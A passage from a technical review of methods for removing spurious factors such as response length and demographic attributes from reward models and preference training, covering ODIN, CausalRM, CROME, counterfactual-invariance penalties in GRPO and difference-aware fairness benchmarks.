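In ODIN's results on general conversations, Kendall's rank correlation between score and length was 0.008, down from 0.422 for an ordinary reward model. The longer of two randomly chosen responses therefore has the higher score about 50% of the time instead of 71%. Within pairs of responses to the same prompt, the improvement was much smaller. ODIN gave the annotators' choice the higher score in 82.4% of the pairs where they chose the longer response, but in only 45.4% of those where they chose the shorter one. Since annotators chose the longer response in 66% of pairs, ODIN must have scored the longer one higher in about 73% of them, compared with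 78% for the ordinary model. ODIN had apparently learned to give lower scores to all responses to prompts that attract long answers, which a penalty on pooled scores allows.

A different test gives stronger evidence that CausalRM uses the right information. Yang, Yang and colleagues replaced the final answer in correct solutions with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases, and the ordinary reward model's fell in 65.0%. Language models trained on CausalRM's scores solved 74.0% of problems from familiar sources and 89.6% from new ones, compared with 67.8% and 83.1% for those trained on the ordinary model's scores. Neither test included ODIN or the MMD penalty.

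Removing the adversary increased the spread across length buckets from 0.03 to 0.13 and lowered accuracy by three to four points. It is unclear from the objective why the adversary reduces length bias. Perhaps length predicted the label only weakly in these data, where the label depends on whether the solution is correct, and so the limit on information kept length out of the representation. If so, the method may do less well where annotators strongly favour long answers.

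### What makes the ignored block spurious

Chen, Zhu and colleagues cite a proof that, without supervision, a network can learn to separate factors only under assumptions about both the model and the data, so they supervise every factor except quality. Yang, Yang and colleagues offer a theorem instead. It assumes that the data come from several environments, that the spurious factors vary between environments while the link from causal factors to reward stays fixed, and that the learned block has the same distribution in every environment. Under these assumptions the causal factors are identifiable, meaning that the learned block contains exactly the same information as they do. But they train CausalRM on a single dataset, and no term in its loss compares environments, so the theorem doesn't cover the method as they use it.

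Ng and colleagues propose two other ways to identify the spurious part. The first uses a surrogate, a recorded variable such as response length or the presence of a concept. They define the non-spurious factors as the largest set of underlying factors that are independent of the surrogate. A variational autoencoder learns two blocks from which it can reconstruct the text, and an HSIC penalty makes one of them independent of the surrogate. The reward model then trains on that block alone.

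Their first theorem states that this block captures exactly the non-spurious factors if the surrogate has a rich enough effect. This means that any set of factor values whose definition involves the spurious factors must differ in probability between at least two values of the surrogate. If the learned block depended on a spurious factor, some range of the block's values would then be more common for one value of the surrogate than for another, which contradicts the block's independence from the surrogate.

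This assumption is much stronger than it looks. Suppose the only spurious factor is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and its mean is 0 for one value of the surrogate and 1 for the other. The interval from 0 to 1 contains 34% of each distribution, so the assumption fails. A block that recorded how far the factor is from 0.5 would have the same distribution for both values, although it contains spurious information. When the factors are continuous and the surrogate has two values, there is always a set that is equally probable under both, because a region more common under one value can be combined with a region more common under the other so that the differences cancel. Ng and colleagues state that two values are enough, and they used two in their test on synthetic data. The theorem for CausalRM relies on the same assumption about environments.

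In practice, the method still recovered most of the right information. On the synthetic data, regressions between the true and learned factors had an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. On the shoe reviews, the reward model's worst accuracy was 60% when it was trained on only the non-spurious block and 55% when it was trained on both blocks.

The definition also has a drawback. If longer answers really are more complete, completeness depends on length, and a block independent of length has to exclude it. The marginal penalty has the same drawback.

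The second answer uses several annotators instead of a surrogate. If one annotator cares about accuracy, clarity and length, and another about accuracy, clarity and politeness, the factors they share are accuracy and clarity. Ng and colleagues prove that the shared factors are identifiable if each annotator's reward is a linear function of the factors and the annotators' preferences vary enough. The shared factors are the non-spurious ones if every annotator cares about all of the non-spurious factors and no spurious factor influences all annotators.

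Both provisos can easily fail. Chen, Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the length bias in reward models to human raters' preference for longer responses. This method counts length as quality if all the annotators share that preference, and it discards accuracy if one annotator can't check facts and ignores accuracy. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a surrogate, so there is no evidence yet on how well the second version works with real annotators.

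### Two versions of the same prompt

Comparing matched inputs avoids the problem of identifying factors, because the two inputs differ only in what should not matter. It also constrains individual examples, whereas groups can match overall even when changing the attribute changes every prediction. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply this to the language model itself, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a person as black or white, or as female or male. When the difference is irrelevant to the request, the two responses should give the same advice in the same tone, though they may differ in harmless details such as pronouns.

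Demir and colleagues compare reward scores because no formula measures whether two pieces of advice are the same. But preference training does not put scores for different prompts on a common scale, so a higher score under the male prompt need not mean a better answer.

Ordinary reinforcement learning never compares the two prompts. Demir and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples 16 responses to each prompt and standardises their rewards within that set, so a constant bonus for one prompt cancels. To find out what remains, they scored identical responses under both prompts with an existing reward model, Skywork. Scores were higher under the white prompt in 69.0% of comparisons and under the male prompt in 73.8%. The average advantage, which cancels, was about 0.24 points in both cases. But each response also received a bonus under the prompt it was written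 for, 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. Because this bonus remains after standardising, training rewards the language model for tailoring its answers to the group.

Demir and colleagues tested several remedies. Reward Symmetrization gives each response the average of two scores, one under its own prompt and one under the other prompt after a program has swapped the demographic words. This doesn't penalise a gap between the two scores, so a response that scores 10 and 2 still beats one that scores 5 and 5. Reward Expectation Matching instead compares the two sets of responses and adds the penalty

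½ (average reward under prompt x − average reward under prompt x′)²

In training, this becomes a correction to each response's reward. The correction is −α times the average score for the response's own prompt minus the average for the other prompt, multiplied by how far the response scores above the average of the other responses to its prompt. Suppose the female prompt's responses average 5 and the male prompt's 7, with α = 0.1. A response that scores one point above the average of the others gains 0.2 under the female prompt and loses 0.2 under the male one. The penalty can therefore close the gap partly by making answers to the higher-scoring prompt worse, although the ordinary reward still favours good answers under both prompts.

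If the gap of 2 came only from a constant in the reward model, the two sets of answers could be identical and the penalty would make them different. The transformed version prevents this by scoring both sets under the same prompt. A program rewrites the responses to the male prompt by swapping words such as "he" and "she", and the reward model scores them under the female prompt, along with the original responses to that prompt. The method then repeats these steps in the other direction. Any constant affects both averages equally, so identical answers give a gap of zero.

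Both versions match only averages. If every answer to one prompt scores 5, while half the answers to the other score 2 and half score 8, the penalty is zero. An MMD penalty with a Gaussian kernel would detect that difference. Neither penalty would distinguish a warm but vague answer from a brisk but detailed one if both earn the same score.

### What the pairs changed

The dataset contains 2,582 pairs, drawn from health questions, general requests to assistants and questions about public figures. One language model wrote the pairs and another checked and labelled them, using a policy that Demir and colleagues developed with domain experts. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 prompts that did not mention people, so that it would begin with little demographic bias. They then trained it on pairs where the attribute should make no difference.

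Ordinary GRPO made the answers more helpful but also more dependent on race and gender. It had the largest gap on Discrim-eval and the lowest accuracy on questions where groups should receive equal treatment. All the remedies reached similar general helpfulness. The transformed version scored highest when three language models judged open-ended answers for stereotypes, changes in tone and unnecessary remarks about the person's group. However, every method left the model more biased on some measures than before reinforcement learning.

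The judges saw one answer at a time, so their scores measure signs of tailoring rather than differences between paired answers. Their agreement was only fair after correcting for chance, although averaging over many pairs reduces the noise.

Another remedy in the study, Response Matching, shows why exact wording is a poor target. It penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts, and it did well on forced-choice benchmarks but much worse on open-ended answers. In one example, a white user asked how to save for the long term, and the model said that race had no bearing on it. When a Black user asked the same question, the model gave advice about Black-led institutions and said that Black Americans are underrepresented in retirement savings. The next-word probabilities differed very little on average, but one inserted phrase changes what the model writes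 after it.

### Training on ties

Matched pairs can also train the reward model. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add pairs of responses that should receive equal scores. For a difference Δ between the two scores, the loss on such a pair is

−½ ( log sigmoid(Δ) + log sigmoid(−Δ) )

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the model can't reduce the loss by shifting all its scores for that prompt.

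Their method, CROME, creates most of these ties without editing any spurious attribute. It pairs two existing answers with an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful for that question, so differences in length or formatting should not matter. CROME also uses a language model to improve or damage one real quality of an answer, such as its factual accuracy, and trains the reward model to prefer the better version. Without these pairs of better and worse versions, a reward model could satisfy all the ties by giving every response the same score.

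On RewardBench, a nine-billion-parameter model that compares two responses directly reached 87.8% accuracy with CROME, compared with 81.2% with ordinary training and 82.5% with an earlier augmentation method. CROME also beat the earlier method on 21 of 23 kinds of superficial change to the text, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code. All the variants with ties beat the one without them, so the ties account for part of the gain.

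However, using irrelevant questions can also leave a preference for length in place. A reward model whose score is relevance multiplied by length gives both answers a score of zero when they are paired with an unrelated question, but it still prefers the longer of two equally relevant answers. Requiring ties on unrelated questions rules out a preference for length that applies everywhere, but removing the preference between relevant answers depends on the network generalising.

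### When an attribute resists editing

Pairs take more work to produce than group labels because someone has to write or generate the second version. A program can easily add or delete a stock phrase, but demographic words are harder. The program that Demir and colleagues used needs rules to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his" and to leave phrases such as "Black Friday" alone. It doesn't change names, and it may swap words that refer to someone other than the person in question. They decided against using a language model because the rewriting has to run on every response sampled during training, and because the model might introduce demographic changes of its own.

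Length may be the hardest case, because no pair of answers differs in length alone. To turn a 100-word answer into a 300-word one, a writer must add either content, which changes the quality, or padding, which is itself a fault. Srivastava and colleagues had the same problem with style. They tried using paraphrases as ties, but rewriting could change the content. They also tried rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one, though the match was imperfect. This second kind of tie still gave the best results on superficially altered text, while ties under irrelevant questions did best on RewardBench.

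Matched pairs suit attributes that a program can change without altering anything else. For length, a penalty that needs only each response's recorded length therefore remains useful, preferably one that compares responses to the same prompt.

### When the attribute should matter

Some requests call for different answers for different groups. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of a shop that bans headwear. Under US law, it may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models they reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault.

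Their own benchmarks contain 16,000 questions, half of which call for distinguishing between groups. The first of two measures is the share of that half on which the model makes the correct distinction. The second divides the number of correct distinctions by that number plus the number of times the model distinguishes between groups it should treat alike. A model that always drew a distinction, and chose the right group whenever there was one, would score 100% on the first measure and 50% on the second.

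Two models from 2024, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored at least 95% on older fairness tests but rarely above 75% on the new ones. Prompts that told a model to avoid bias nearly always lowered its score on the first measure. For example, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led the models to also make them where they should not.

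A blanket penalty can't express this difference because it applies the same λ to every prompt. For example, a penalty might require a reward model to give a response the same score whether the prompt mentions women or men. That would be right for cooking instructions, but it would also require a list of male film-makers to score the same whether the user asked for notable female film-makers or male ones.

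The remedy is to record for each prompt whether the attribute is relevant. Demir and colleagues labelled 1,737 of their pairs as invariant (the answer should not change), 379 as dependent (the answer should change) and 466 as agnostic (either kind of answer is acceptable). In a second experiment they trained on invariant pairs, dependent pairs and prompts that mentioned no group, but applied the penalty only to the invariant pairs. The judges' scores for dependent prompts stayed close to their starting level, but fell under ordinary GRPO. The transformed penalty also improved open-ended answers to invariant prompts.

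The separation was incomplete. The gap on Discrim-eval grew as much as it did without the penalty, and the model trained with the transformed penalty answered fewer of Wang, Phan and colleagues' difference questions correctly than the model trained with ordinary GRPO. The penalty apparently still pushed the model somewhat towards equal treatment on questions where equal treatment was wrong.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models can often recognise the relevant differences, but make such errors because they fall back on the simpler rule of equal treatment when they must identify a difference and decide what follows from it in one step. Separating the two steps significantly improved results on four benchmarks across ten models. This method changes how the model reasons and requires no penalty.

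To train with a selective penalty, someone still has to decide which prompts belong in which class. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that these labels depend on value judgements that people could dispute. They plan to release the pairs but not their scoring rubrics or data splits, because they don't want to present their own view of when race or gender matters as the correct one.
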